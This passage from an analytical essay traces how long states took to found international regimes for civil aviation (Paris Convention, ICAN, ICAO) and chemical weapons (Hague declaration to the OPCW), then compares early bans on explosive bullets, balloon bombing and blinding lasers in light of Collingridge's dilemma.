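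Accounts of the breakdown differ. A secret report for Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence attributed it to a dispute over who controlled the air. Britain held that a state's sovereignty extends to the air above its soil, while Germany and several others held that the air is free to all. Sand, de Sousa Freitas and Pratt, in *An Historical Survey of International Air Law before the Second World War*, argue that delegates had mostly accepted state control by the end. They blame a political quarrel over whether a state had to apply the same restrictions to its own aircraft as to foreign ones, and think the delegates would almost certainly have compromised if the talks had resumed.

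The two accounts are closer than they look, because a state that must treat foreign aircraft like its own can't easily shut them out, and Britain wanted to be able to. The Spectator, which approved of the adjournment, compared an open sky to a Channel tunnel and argued that it was better to agree to nothing for a while. In 1911 Parliament gave the government power to close British airspace. The secret report shows that officials wanted such a law partly to prove to other countries that Britain would not give way, so a compromise was probably further off than Sand and his co-authors suppose.

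The First World War settled the argument. Neutral countries closed their airspace, and the Dutch shot down aircraft that ignored the ban. Britain's air arm grew from about 150 aircraft to 22,000. In 1917 the British government, which had been so hostile in 1910, set up a committee to plan for civil flying after the war.

### The Paris Convention and its commission

In January 1919 Georges Clemenceau, who presided over the peace conference in Paris, proposed a commission to write an aviation treaty. The commission held its first working session on March 17 and had a treaty ready for signature within seven months. It worked quickly because it reused much of the 1910 draft, often word for word. States therefore had most of the text for 9.3 of the 15.8 years between the Wrights' flight and the Paris Convention, but had not agreed on the principle behind it.

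Article 1 gave every state complete and exclusive sovereignty over the air above its territory. Each member promised to let the others' civil aircraft fly over its territory in peacetime, on conditions it could set. The convention entered into force on July 11, 1922, 18.6 years after the Wrights' flight, and the International Commission for Air Navigation (ICAN) met in Paris for the first time that day.

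ICAN's main power was over the convention's eight technical annexes, which covered matters such as aircraft markings, airworthiness, pilots' licences, lights and signals, maps and weather reports. ICAO's *The 1919 Paris Convention* notes that these annexes had the same legal force as the treaty's articles, yet ICAN could amend them itself. An amendment needed three-quarters of the possible votes and then bound every member without any parliament having to ratify it. Few international bodies have had that power since. ICAN's secretariat had only 28 staff in 1939.

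ICAN could not open air routes, because an airline that wanted to cross a country needed that country's consent, and governments bargained hard over it. ICAN also could not stop members from closing their airspace. Just before the Second World War, Italy banned flights over its entire north-western, northern and north-eastern frontiers. ICAN could not add a new annex either. Members signed a protocol for one on radio in June 1935 but never ratified it.

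The convention had 33 members in 1940, when the world had about 50 sovereign states. ICAO's *ICAN's Global prospects reduced to regionalism* lists the United States, the Soviet Union, China, Germany, Mexico and Brazil among the non-members, though it adds that they applied most of the convention's principles. The United States stayed out partly because ICAN formally came under the League of Nations, which it had refused to join. Two of the treaty's articles also put countries off. One barred aircraft from non-member states unless they had special permission, and the other gave some members more votes than others.

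Spain declined to join because it would have had fewer votes than France or Italy. In 1926 it launched a rival convention for Spain, Portugal and Latin America, which few states ratified. ICAN's members agreed to relax the rule on non-members' aircraft as early as October 1922, but equal voting did not take effect until May 1933, 10.8 years after the convention did.

By then the Americas had their own treaty, the Havana Convention, which 21 states signed on February 20, 1928. Sixteen of them, including the United States, eventually ratified it. The convention made it easier for American airlines to fly throughout the hemisphere, but ICAO points out that it set no uniform technical standards and created no permanent body.

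### Counting from the first airlines

In 1903 there was little civil air travel for an international body to govern. The RAF Museum's *World Aviation in 1919* dates the first regular international passenger service to March 22, 1919, when the Farman company began flying once a week between Paris and Brussels. The first daily service, between London and Paris, followed on August 25, according to the museum's *British Civil Aviation in 1919*. The table gives the founding lags in years.

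| Clock starts at | Paris Convention signed (October 13, 1919) | Paris Convention in force (July 11, 1922) | Chicago Convention signed (December 7, 1944) | ICAO begins work (April 4, 1947) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wright brothers' flight (December 17, 1903) | 15.8 | 18.6 | 41.0 | 43.3 |
| Blériot's Channel crossing (July 25, 1909) | 10.2 | 13.0 | 35.4 | 37.7 |
| Weekly Paris–Brussels service (March 22, 1919) | 0.6 | 3.3 | 25.7 | 28.0 |
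| Daily London–Paris service (August 25, 1919) | 0.1 | 2.9 | 25.3 | 27.6 |

If the lag should be measured from when the activity a regime governs begins, 1919 is a much fairer starting point than 1903. By that measure, states wrote the rules for international air travel almost as soon as it existed. The commission drafting them held its first working session five days before the first Paris–Brussels flight.

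Two facts limit what the 0.6-year lag shows. First, the war had delayed both airlines and diplomacy, so the short lag partly reflects the date of the armistice. Germany restored civil flying only in January 1919, and Britain only that May. Second, the Paris Convention also covered private flights across borders, which had worried governments since before 1910. Blériot's crossing is a better starting point for the regulation of those flights, and it gives a lag of 10.2 years. The Wrights' flight is hard to defend as a starting point for either airlines or cross-border flying, because it carried no passengers and crossed no border.

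### Plans to take aircraft away from states

ICAN regulated aircraft that belonged to governments and companies. Between the wars, many people, especially in Britain, wanted an international body to own the larger aircraft. Zaidi's *Controlling Scientific War* (2021) traces the idea to British supporters of the League in the 1920s, such as Philip Noel-Baker and David Davies. Aircraft seemed to be policing the British Empire cheaply and effectively, and these men thought the League could use them to enforce international law.

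Fear of bombing gave the idea a wider audience. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a senior minister and former prime minister, warned that "the bomber will always get through". *World police for world peace* records that he also spoke favourably, though without much hope, of abolishing the world's air forces and putting civil aviation under international control. The two measures went together because a ground crew could turn an airliner into a bomber. If states abolished only their air forces, the country with the most airliners would have the greatest air power.

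The World Disarmament Conference opened in Geneva in February 1932, and the French war minister, André Tardieu, immediately proposed an international police force and international ownership of civil air transport. The League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932) describes the ownership plan. Only new bodies called International Air Transport Unions could own transport aircraft above a certain weight. They would choose the routes, license the pilots and hire international companies to do the flying. States would keep light aircraft, and their factories would share the orders for new airliners. The League could requisition the whole fleet at any time, for example to act against an aggressor.

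The French delegation maintained that all the difficulties could "easily be surmounted", but it had not yet settled how the unions would vote or what the weight limit would be, which the memorandum gives as an unknown number of tons.

Other governments doubted France's motives. The Germans asked where the disarmament was. According to Time's *Arms for Disarmament*, the Italians joked that Tardieu, facing 57 armed states, had proposed to create a 58th. *France and the World Disarmament Conference* cites French diplomatic archives to support a contemporary's charge that the plan's drafters did not intend to disarm.

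Countries far from Europe had less to fear from bombers and saw little reason to give up their airlines. On April 3, 1933, Argentina, Canada, Japan and the United States declared that international control of civil aviation outside Europe was unacceptable. Even the British government proposed only supervision or international control, not internationalisation, as Anthony Eden, then a minister, told the Commons in June 1935 (Hansard, 1935).

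The plan to abolish military aircraft depended on a plan to control civil ones. Foreign Secretary Sir John Simon said in July 1934 that he knew of no government that had explicitly opposed abolishing military aviation (Hansard, 1934). But governments generally recognised that abolition was impracticable without a way to prevent the misuse of airliners, and nobody had produced a scheme that the rest would accept. By then, Germany had walked out of the conference in October 1933, and the conference had adjourned without a treaty in June 1934.

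Zaidi's chapter *The Shape of Things to Come* (2021) argues that the British proposals always expressed national pride in aviation and in Britain's strength in the air, as well as fear of bombing and of German aviation. If that is right, other countries had some reason to suspect that an international air force would serve British interests, much as Soviet officials later expected an international atomic authority to be American.

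The French air unions also resembled the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946 in that both would have owned only what states could turn to war. Zaidi shows that internationalists turned from aircraft to atomic energy after August 1945 and brought their ideas with them. The UN Charter asks members to keep air force units ready for joint action, but the UN never formed an air force. If only international ownership of large aircraft counts as the end event, aviation has still not reached it, almost 123 years after the Wrights' flight.

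### Why states replaced the Paris Convention

Some British planners revived the idea of international ownership during the Second World War. By then, Zaidi writes, one of their aims was to stop American aviation from spreading around the world. Most American internationalists sided with their government and industry in wanting as little regulation as possible.

The United States invited allied and neutral countries to Chicago, where they met from November 1 to December 7, 1944. The Soviet Union declined, and did not join ICAO until November 1970. The delegates agreed on technical rules and a permanent organisation, but not on how to divide up routes and traffic. *Back to the Future*, published by the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA), says that Roosevelt and Churchill both thought the convention a failure for this reason. Governments went back to bargaining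 over routes, usually two at a time. ICAO, like ICAN before it, has therefore never had power over routes.

States could in principle have amended the Paris Convention instead. ICAO's explanation is that air transport had grown so much during the war that the Paris and Havana treaties were no longer adequate. This explains the need for new rules better than the need for a new treaty. Membership was probably the larger problem. The United States had become the leading power in civil aviation but had never joined the Paris Convention. The convention's link to the League had kept it out, and the League was now dying. Amending the convention's articles also required the consent of its members, including Japan, with which the Allies were still at war. A new treaty avoided these problems and could also replace the Havana Convention.

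Much of ICAN survived the change. The twelve draft annexes from Chicago built on ICAN's eight. Albert Roper, the French official who had helped draft the Paris Convention and run ICAN's secretariat from the start, became secretary general of the provisional organisation. He held both jobs until ICAN closed. The provisional organisation's council first met in Montreal on August 15, 1945, and ICAO took over from it on April 4, 1947. ICAO later inherited ICAN's assets and its Paris offices.

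The Chicago Convention opens with the same principle of complete and exclusive sovereignty. Under Krasner's test, a regime survives as long as its principles and norms do, so the 1944 convention, signed 25.2 years after the Paris one, looks more like a revision than a founding. Four decades is still a fair answer to the narrower question of how long the United States and most other countries took to agree to a single organisation for civil aviation.

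### How ICAO changes its rules

Like ICAN, ICAO keeps its technical rules in annexes so that it can change them without a new treaty. Its Council, which the member states elect every three years, adopts an amendment by a two-thirds vote and sends it to all members. The amendment takes effect after three months, or longer if the Council decides, unless a majority of members register disapproval. A state that cannot or will not follow a standard may notify ICAO that its own practice differs. This option makes the system easier to join but less binding than ICAN's.

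Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared on March 8, 2014, between Kuala Lumpur and Beijing with 239 people on board. In November 2015 the ICAO Council adopted a standard requiring airlines to track large airliners at least every 15 minutes over oceans where air traffic controllers receive their positions less often than that. The revision lag was 1.7 years to adoption and 4.7 years to November 8, 2018, when the standard began to apply.

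Rules that require new equipment take longer. In March 2016 ICAO's Council adopted a standard requiring new large airliners in distress to transmit their position automatically at least once a minute. ICAO first planned to apply the standard from January 2021 but postponed it to January 1, 2025, 10.8 years after the disappearance of Malaysia Airlines Flight 370.

Amending the convention itself is even slower, because two-thirds of the members must ratify the change. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner on September 1, 1983, ICAO's Assembly adopted an article against using weapons on civil aircraft in flight on May 10, 1984. But the article did not enter into force until October 1, 1998, a revision lag of 15.1 years from the shootdown.

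Before MH370, another airliner had vanished over an ocean in the satellite age. Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on June 1, 2009, and searchers took nearly two years to find the main wreckage. In December 2009, French investigators recommended that regulators, including ICAO, study making airliners transmit basic flight data regularly. The lag to the start of 15-minute tracking is 9.4 years if counted from the Air France crash, twice the figure for MH370.

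## From gas warfare to the Chemical Weapons Convention

In 1899, before any army had poison gas in usable form, states agreed not to fire gas shells at one another. By contrast, they had no rules for aeroplanes when Blériot landed near Dover in 1909. German troops carried out the first large gas attack near Ypres in Belgium on April 22, 1915, almost 16 years after the agreement on gas shells. The lags in the table are counted from that attack, as is the usual figure of eight decades for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The last row includes the convention's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

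| Step | Date | Years after Ypres | What it bans | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague Declaration signed | July 29, 1899 | −15.7 | Gas projectiles, in wars between members | Nobody |
| Geneva Protocol signed | June 17, 1925 | 10.2 | Use of gas and germs in war | Nobody |
| Geneva Protocol in force | February 8, 1928 | 12.8 | The same | Nobody |
| Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature | April 10, 1972 | 57.0 | Possession of biological weapons only | No inspectorate |
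| US–Soviet accord signed | June 1, 1990 | 75.1 | Production, and most of the two countries' stocks | Each other's inspectors |
| Chemical Weapons Convention signed | January 13, 1993 | 77.7 | Possession, production and use | Nobody yet |
| Convention in force, OPCW founded | April 29, 1997 | 82.0 | The same | OPCW inspectors |

The lags range from −15.7 to 82.0 years because states gave up very different things at each step. They renounced one kind of projectile in 1899, the use of gas in war in 1925, and the possession of chemical weapons in 1993.

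The choice of starting event matters less here than it did for spaceflight. French troops fired tear gas rifle grenades from August 1914, and German gunners tried irritant shells that October and again in January 1915, but 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare* describes all of these as ineffective. Counting from August 1914 would change each figure by only about eight months.

### The ban of 1899

Russia called the Hague conference of 1899 because it feared the effect of industry on armaments. The conference failed to limit armaments, but it produced the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*. The states that joined it agreed not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". The promise applied only in wars between those states, and it lapsed if any other state joined either side. The declaration did not cover making or storing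 gas, and it assigned no one to investigate complaints.

In *The World's Red Line*, the political scientist Richard Price (2013) thinks delegates agreed so easily because no army had the weapon yet. They wanted a grand peace conference to produce a result, and they gave up nothing by agreeing.

At Ypres, German troops opened more than 5,700 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas to the French, Algerian, British and Canadian lines. The journalist Dave Roos puts the amount at about 170 tonnes. Because the troops used no projectiles, the wording of the 1899 ban did not cover the attack. Harold Tennant, a junior war minister, admitted this in the House of Commons on May 18, 1915, but added that the ban had obviously been aimed at the gas and not the means of spreading it (Hansard 1915).

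That June the Cologne Gazette published a semi-official German defence, which New Zealand's Evening Post carried as *Defence of Use of Gas* (1915). According to the defence, the Hague rule was meant to prevent mass killing without a chance of escape, as when gas shells fall on men who can't see them coming. Gas drifting on the wind, it claimed, was more like flooding an enemy out of his trenches, which Germany's opponents had done in Flanders.

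This was a poor argument even in 1915. The same conference had adopted general rules for war on land, and Nonproliferation eLearning's *Evolution of the Norm against Chemical Weapons* notes that these banned poison and poisoned weapons altogether.

The loophole soon stopped mattering. Britain copied the cylinder method at Loos in September 1915, but cylinders depended on the wind, so armies on both sides moved to shells and mortar bombs, which delivered most of the gas used in the war, in plain breach of the declaration. A tighter text would probably have failed too. Once each side could accuse the other of starting gas warfare, no government expected to gain by holding back, and no neutral body existed to establish the facts. The ban lapsed under its own terms by April 1917 at the latest, when the United States, which had never joined the declaration, entered the war. By the end of the war,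 gas had killed or injured about 496,000 people from France, Germany, Britain and the United States alone.

The lag of −15.7 years is measured to the 1899 declaration, which did little for soldiers in 1915 but may have made the next agreement easier to reach. Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that delegates accepted the bans of 1922 and 1925 because they believed they were only restating an existing rule, and that without the 1899 text those bans would probably have failed.

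### From Versailles to Geneva

The first ban on possessing chemical weapons came only 4.2 years after Ypres, when the Treaty of Versailles, signed on June 28, 1919, forbade a defeated Germany to make, hold or import them. The victors were slow to accept the same rule for themselves. In 1920 a League of Nations commission of military officers called gas a cruel method of war, though no crueler than some others when used against soldiers. It thought that limits on peacetime production would not prevent wartime use, and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question.

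Experts at the Washington naval conference came to much the same view in January 1922. They thought states could at most agree not to use gas against cities, as they might with high explosives. The American delegation overrode its own experts by appealing to public opinion, and on February 6 the five main naval powers signed a treaty that banned the use of gas completely. The treaty also restricted submarines. France objected to those restrictions and refused to ratify it, so it never took effect.

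Price and Tannenwald describe how the chemical industry and the gas warfare departments, especially in Britain and America, exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and keep their budgets. Their campaign frightened the public into wanting a ban.

*The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) traces the next attempt to a conference on the arms trade, where on May 7, 1925, the American delegate Theodore Burton proposed a ban on exporting poison gas. Countries without a large chemical industry objected that they would have no gas while their neighbours could keep making it. Delegates concluded that an export ban made little sense unless everybody also gave up using gas. Many wanted to leave that to a special conference, but Switzerland and the United States pressed them to act at once. The delegates took the 1922 wording, added germ warfare at Poland's insistence, and signed the result as a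 separate protocol 41 days after Burton's proposal, on June 17.

The Geneva Protocol covers every means of delivery, so it closed the loophole of 1899. But it does not address possession, and NTI's *Geneva Protocol* notes that the treaty has no means of verification. The United States, which had proposed the talks on gas, did not ratify the protocol until April 10, 1975, almost 50 years after it was signed.

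### What blocked a ban on possession

States signed the convention 67.6 years after the protocol. Part of the difficulty lay in the protocol itself. Its members bound themselves only towards one another, and many joined with a reservation, a statement limiting what a state accepts. Under the usual reservation, the protocol would stop binding a state towards any enemy that broke it or whose allies did. This made the protocol a promise not to use gas first. Governments could therefore keep stockpiles lawfully and justify them as necessary for retaliation.

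On May 13, 1991, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CWC Timeline*, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would renounce the use of chemical weapons for any reason, including retaliation, once a convention took effect, and would destroy its whole stock within ten years of that date. Less than three months earlier, American forces had beaten Iraq, which had used gas before, without using any themselves. The convention's members promise never to use chemical weapons "under any circumstances", and most states have since withdrawn their reservations to the protocol.

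Another obstacle was that some chemical weapons also have civilian uses. Chlorine disinfects water and phosgene is used to make plastics, but both killed soldiers in the First World War. René Viviani of France told a League committee in 1920 that states could not prevent the use of gas without preventing its manufacture, which would be harder to do for gas than for guns. A list of banned substances would either have shut down useful factories or left out any weapons chemists invented later.

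League experts found a way round this within a few years. Under their solution, now known as the general purpose criterion, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless somebody holds it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, also by Zanders, traces the first full version to the draft treaty of the World Disarmament Conference of 1932–34, the same conference that failed to agree on aircraft. States had a workable definition about 60 years before they signed the convention that uses it, so dual-use chemistry can't explain most of the delay.

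A rule about purpose is hard to check, though, because a tank of phosgene looks the same whatever its owner intends. Inspectors have to compare quantities, records and equipment, so they need access to private factories as well as military bases. The United Nations Audiovisual Library of International Law (2011) identifies the main obstacle as the need for a verification system that was effective without being too intrusive.

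The ban on biological weapons shows how much time states could save by leaving out inspection. Negotiators took up chemical and biological weapons in 1968 and then separated them. The Biological Weapons Convention bans possession but has no inspectorate, and states began signing it 20.8 years before the Chemical Weapons Convention. Some of that difference may reflect the weapons themselves, since experts consulted by the League of Nations in 1923–24 already doubted that germs would be much use to an army, as nobody can aim or contain them. With no inspectors to check compliance, the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme until defectors exposed it (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

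The Soviet Union resisted chemical weapons inspections for years. In 1983 it declined an invitation to Utah to see how inspectors might verify the destruction of stocks. In April 1984 it immediately dismissed an American draft treaty that relied on inspections, but the draft still became the basis for the talks. The Soviet position changed on August 6, 1987, when the foreign minister accepted mandatory "challenge" inspections, which a member can demand at a suspect site and the host cannot refuse. Two months later foreign diplomats visited the Soviet chemical weapons base at Shikhany. In February 1989 the United States held a trial inspection at a private chemical plant to test whether inspectors could work without disrupting the business, and other countries followed with their own trials.

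The Cold War made all this harder and long kept the subject off the agenda. President Truman withdrew the Geneva Protocol from the Senate in 1947. Apart from the conference of 1932–34 and some clauses in plans for general disarmament in 1962, governments hardly discussed a ban on possession until August 15, 1968, when the disarmament conference in Geneva took it up. So 43.2 of the 67.6 years had passed before steady work on the problem began. The length of the talks depends on the starting event. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, counts 12 years of negotiation, which fits a working group set up in March 1980. John Walker (2022), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention was a long time in the making*, counts about twenty, from the biological treaty of 1972. Walker, who worked on arms control at the British Foreign Office from 1985, credits the end of the Cold War with part of the success.

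### Iraq's gas attacks and the final agreement

Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents in its war with Iran between 1980 and 1988, and killed thousands of civilians with gas in the Kurdish town of Halabja in March 1988. The dates only partly support the claim in The Conversation's *How chemical weapons became taboo and why they still are* that Halabja spurred the convention, since the Soviet concession on inspections came seven months before the attack and the American draft nearly four years before. Iraq's earlier attacks are a more likely spur. The UN confirmed them in 1984, and in 1985 a group of exporting countries, the Australia Group, began coordinating controls on the chemicals used to make such weapons. The war probably made governments keener to finish the convention, but it did not start the talks or settle the argument over inspection.

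On June 1, 1990, Bush and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to stop making chemical weapons and to cut each country's stock to 5,000 tons by 2002, with inspectors present during the destruction. The accord never took effect, but it showed other governments that the two countries with the largest stocks were prepared to give up most of them. In June 1992 the German chairman of the Geneva talks proposed a complete text, with his own compromises wherever members still disagreed. The conference adopted a final version on September 3, 5.1 years after the Soviet concession.

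The convention opened for signature in Paris on January 13, 1993, and 130 states signed almost at once. It then needed 65 ratifications and a working inspectorate. A preparatory commission spent four years hiring staff and settling procedures that the negotiators had left open. The United States ratified only on April 25, 1997, four days before the convention took effect.

Unlike the IAEA in 1957, the OPCW could inspect from the start. Members had to declare their weapons and the factories that had made them, and inspectors watched their destruction. Inspectors also routinely visit civil chemical plants. Members can demand a challenge inspection of any site, although none did so in the convention's first 25 years. Eight countries declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents. The United States destroyed the last of it on July 7, 2023, 26.2 years after the convention entered into force and long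 after the ten years Bush had promised.

### Was the regime 82 years late?

Price describes a taboo against gas that grew over more than a century, helped by repeated legal bans, fear for civilians and some lucky timing. In his account, each war without gas made the next use more shocking, and the convention of 1997 completed a norm that had been working, imperfectly, since 1925. By that measure, counting the 82 years from Ypres to the OPCW overstates how long states took to deal with gas.

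Price's best evidence is the Second World War, in which even Hitler did not use gas on the battlefields of Europe. Price accepts that fear of retaliation, the simplest explanation, largely held Hitler back. But he and Tannenwald argue that it can't explain American restraint in the Pacific, where US forces faced Japanese troops dug into caves and had little to fear from retaliation. An American general called gas the most promising weapon against them. Price and Tannenwald also point out that armies entered the war poorly prepared for gas, partly because of legal and moral opposition to it between the wars.

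Neither the United States nor Japan had ratified the Geneva Protocol at the time, so a treaty obligation can't explain American restraint. This is better evidence for a taboo than for the law having worked from 1925. Price also mentions President Roosevelt's personal dislike of gas, and wonders whether Truman would have used it had the island fighting gone on for another year or two. The norm was not very secure if it might have depended on Roosevelt staying alive.

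Scharre and Lamberth (2022) argue the opposite in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, that fear of reprisal restrains armies in the heat of war and international disapproval does not. The two most serious breaches since 1925 fit their view. Italy gassed Ethiopians in 1935–36 and Iraq gassed Iranians in the 1980s, although all four countries had joined the protocol. Neither Ethiopia nor Iran could retaliate on anything like the same scale.

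Fear of reprisal explains less well why strong armies refrained from using chemical weapons against weak ones. Price and Tannenwald list Korea, the French wars in Indochina and Algeria, and the Soviet war in Afghanistan as examples. They also list Vietnam, which is more doubtful because Nonproliferation eLearning describes American conduct there as systematic use of chemical weapons. Price argues that defoliants and napalm do not belong to the banned category. Fear of reprisal probably explains most of the restraint between equally strong opponents, and the taboo some of the restraint towards weaker ones.

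Violators' behaviour also suggests that the norm grew stronger. In 1915 Germany argued openly that gas was no crueller than shellfire, and in the 1920s an American senator defended it as the humane choice. Iraq denied using gas until the last year of its war, and then pleaded self-defence without claiming that gas was acceptable. After a large attack in Syria in August 2013, both sides denied responsibility, and Price took this as a sign in *Taboo or Not Taboo* (2013) that the attack had reinforced the taboo. E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* is more sceptical, noting that the threatened military strikes never came and that prosecutions looked unlikely. Syria joined the convention that autumn but went on using chemical weapons, so Price's conclusion now looks premature.

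The two readings are about different rules. A ban on use can work to some extent without inspectors, because victims know they have been gassed. Scharre and Lamberth add that "no gas" is a simple line, which makes it easier for each side to see what the other expects. But anyone can hide a stockpile, so a ban on possession does little without inspection. A lag of 10.2 years is a fair founding lag for the rule against use, though that rule has been broken several times. The lag is 82.0 years for the rule that states give up their weapons and let others check. The taboo on use did little to shorten this second lag, since the largest stocks belonged to countries that rarely or never used them. By Krasner's test, the convention founded a new regime, because it ended the right to hold gas and to retaliate with it.

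### Adding Novichok agents to the lists

The convention's three lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine what members must declare and what inspectors routinely check. The ban itself is broader because, as Walker explains, the general purpose criterion covers every toxic chemical, including those not yet discovered in 1993.

On March 4, 2018, in Salisbury, England, attackers poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. The convention already banned using it, but its schedules did not list it. On November 27, 2019, the OPCW's members agreed to add Novichok agents to the schedules, and the change took effect on June 7, 2020. The revision lag was 1.7 years to the decision and 2.3 years to the date it took effect. Members could act this quickly partly because the convention lets them change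 the schedules without ratifying a new treaty, much as ICAO can change its annexes.

The Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov revealed the Novichok programme in 1992, before states signed the convention. The lag is about 27 years when counted from his disclosure.

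## Rules agreed before a technology was used

The gas declaration of 1899 came 15.7 years before the gas attack at Ypres. It was a pre-emptive rule, meaning one that states agree before a technology exists or is widely used. A negative founding lag like this lets governments act before anybody suffers. But the declaration did not prevent gas warfare, whereas the much later Chemical Weapons Convention led states to destroy their stocks.

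A treaty can also come after a technology is first used but before it is used in the way the treaty bans. The Outer Space Treaty came after Sputnik but banned nuclear weapons in orbit before any state had put one there. Neil Renic, who studies the ethics and law of war, sorts rules by whether they come before a weapon's first use in battle, while it is new and still rare, or after long and wide use, according to *Regulating Autonomous Weapons* (2020), the University of Oxford's notice for one of his seminars.

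States have seldom tried to regulate a weapon early. Three cases where they did are explosive bullets, aerial bombing and blinding lasers. These cases come from different periods, and the rules worked to very different degrees. States adopted some rule in all three, so these cases can't show how often early attempts succeed. The table gives the founding lags in years.

| Rule | Clock starts at | Founding lag |
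|---|---|---|
| Ban on small explosive projectiles (December 11, 1868) | Russia develops an explosive bullet (1863) | about 5 |
| | Russia adapts it to burst in soft targets (1867) | about 1 |
| Five-year ban on bombing from balloons (July 29, 1899) | First free balloon flight with people aboard (November 21, 1783) | 115.7 |
| | Wright brothers' flight (December 17, 1903) | −4.4 |
| | First bombing from an aeroplane (November 1, 1911) | −12.3 |
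| Ban on blinding laser weapons (October 13, 1995) | First laser (May 16, 1960) | 35.4 |
| | Lasers that could blind soldiers go on sale (early 1995) | less than 1 |

Even the ban on blinding laser weapons, the standard example of a successful pre-emptive rule, came 35 years after the first laser. It was early only because no army had yet routinely used lasers to blind people.

### Collingridge's dilemma

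The British scholar David Collingridge made the best-known argument about timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can control it easily but don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time those effects are obvious, the technology is so entrenched that controlling it is expensive and slow.

Scharre and Lamberth describe much the same problem for weapons. A new weapon is easier to ban in that no army depends on it yet and no branch of the military exists to defend it, but governments also don't know how useful it will be and hesitate to give up something that might win a war. Campaigners also have no victims to point to. When delegates discussed gas shells in 1899, the American Alfred Thayer Mahan objected that nobody could yet show them to be especially cruel.

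Before a weapon is used, states often know less about how useful it will be than about the harm it will do. In 1867, anyone could work out what a bullet would do if it exploded inside a person. Ignorance about a weapon's usefulness can help negotiators, because states will agree to give up a weapon they think they won't need, but they may change their minds once they learn more.

The dilemma therefore implies a trade-off, but it does not show which lag is best and gives no reason to think it is the shortest or the most negative one. Renic, in *New Blog post*, suggests the moment of "viability", when people expect a battle-ready version of the weapon soon. By then the threat is believable, but armies do not yet rely on the weapon.

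Collingridge's own answer was to stop relying on forecasts and keep decisions easy to reverse. ICAO's annexes and the chemical weapons schedules work somewhat like this. On this view, a regime can start early and be partly wrong if it can revise its rules quickly.

### Explosive bullets and blinding lasers

The Russian army designed its 1863 explosive bullet to blow up ammunition stores, and it went off only against hard surfaces. The 1867 version also exploded in soft targets, including people. Russia offered to give it up if others would, and called a conference in St Petersburg. The resulting declaration banned explosive or inflammable projectiles weighing less than 400 grams, roughly the weight of a 30-millimetre shell. It bound its 19 members only "in case of war among themselves" (quoted by Finabel, an organisation of European armies, 2026). Britain had pushed for this restriction to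 wars among members, which left it free to use the bullets in its colonial wars.

Scharre and Lamberth find that states have kept to the purpose of this ban, which was to spare soldiers needless suffering, but not to its wording. Armies now routinely fire tracer rounds, small grenades and exploding bullets meant for equipment, all of which break the rule as written because they weigh less than 400 grams. But armies have not commonly used bullets meant to explode inside a body. From cases like this, Scharre and Lamberth conclude that early rules are more likely to last if they name what a weapon is intended to do than if they depend on technical details, because nobody can predict how those details will change.

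They cite the ban on blinding lasers as the model. Sweden and Switzerland proposed it in 1986 at a conference of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the body that looks after the laws of war. The proposal made no progress for years because most governments, as Renic wrote for the ICRC (2019), dismissed such weapons as "science fiction". The ICRC held meetings of experts and in 1994 published a pamphlet comparing lasers to the gas that had blinded soldiers in the First World War. Much of the indifference ended early in 1995, when manufacturers began advertising two laser weapons that could be used against people. The United States, which had opposed a ban, cancelled its own research programme and changed sides.

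States adopted the ban on blinding lasers on October 13, 1995, as a protocol to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), to which members can add rules on particular weapons. It covers lasers designed to blind people permanently, but not lasers that dazzle them temporarily, or accidental injuries from lasers that armies use to aim or measure distance. The wording sets no limit on power or wavelength, so better lasers have not made it obsolete.

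This case fits Renic's idea of viability very well, and it fits Scharre and Lamberth's advice on wording, but it is weak evidence for either because armies had little need for the banned weapon. As Scharre and Lamberth point out, an army can use a dazzler to put an enemy out of action temporarily, so it loses hardly anything by giving up permanent blinding. A badly worded ban might therefore have lasted just as long.

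The gas declaration may have given later negotiators something to build on, but the bullet bans are better evidence that early rules do this. In the 1890s Britain began making an expanding bullet at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, after complaints that its new rifle left wounds too small to stop an attacker. The government argued that the bullet was legal because it didn't explode. At The Hague in 1899, the president of the commission replied that the proposed ban used much the same language as Britain had accepted at St Petersburg in 1868. The conference banned expanding bullets 30.6 years after the St Petersburg agreement, and Britain accepted the ban in 1907.

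Other delegations were also glad to take a useful weapon away from Britain, so the old declaration was not the only cause. But delegates did cite it, and it became the basis for a wider rule even though its signatories had limited it to wars among themselves.

### The balloon ban

The same conference of 1899 banned the dropping of projectiles and explosives from balloons. Austrian forces had tried to bomb Venice from unmanned balloons in 1849, to little effect. Delegates worried that balloonists could not aim and would hit civilians, but they limited the ban to five years because they expected steerable airships that would be more accurate. France, Germany, Italy and Russia were among the states that ratified the ban, but Britain refused to.

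The ban had lapsed by the time of the second Hague conference in 1907. Scharre and Lamberth write that states reaffirmed it there. The conference did adopt a renewed ban, but few of the major powers accepted it. France, Germany and Italy had made progress in aeronautics and no longer wanted it. Britain, which had opposed the original ban, now supported it because it feared that aircraft would threaten its command of the sea. On November 1, 1911, during Italy's war with the Ottoman Empire, the Italian pilot Giulio Gavotti dropped small bombs by hand on Ottoman positions in Libya. Italy had not joined the renewed ban, so the attack did not break any commitment it had made.

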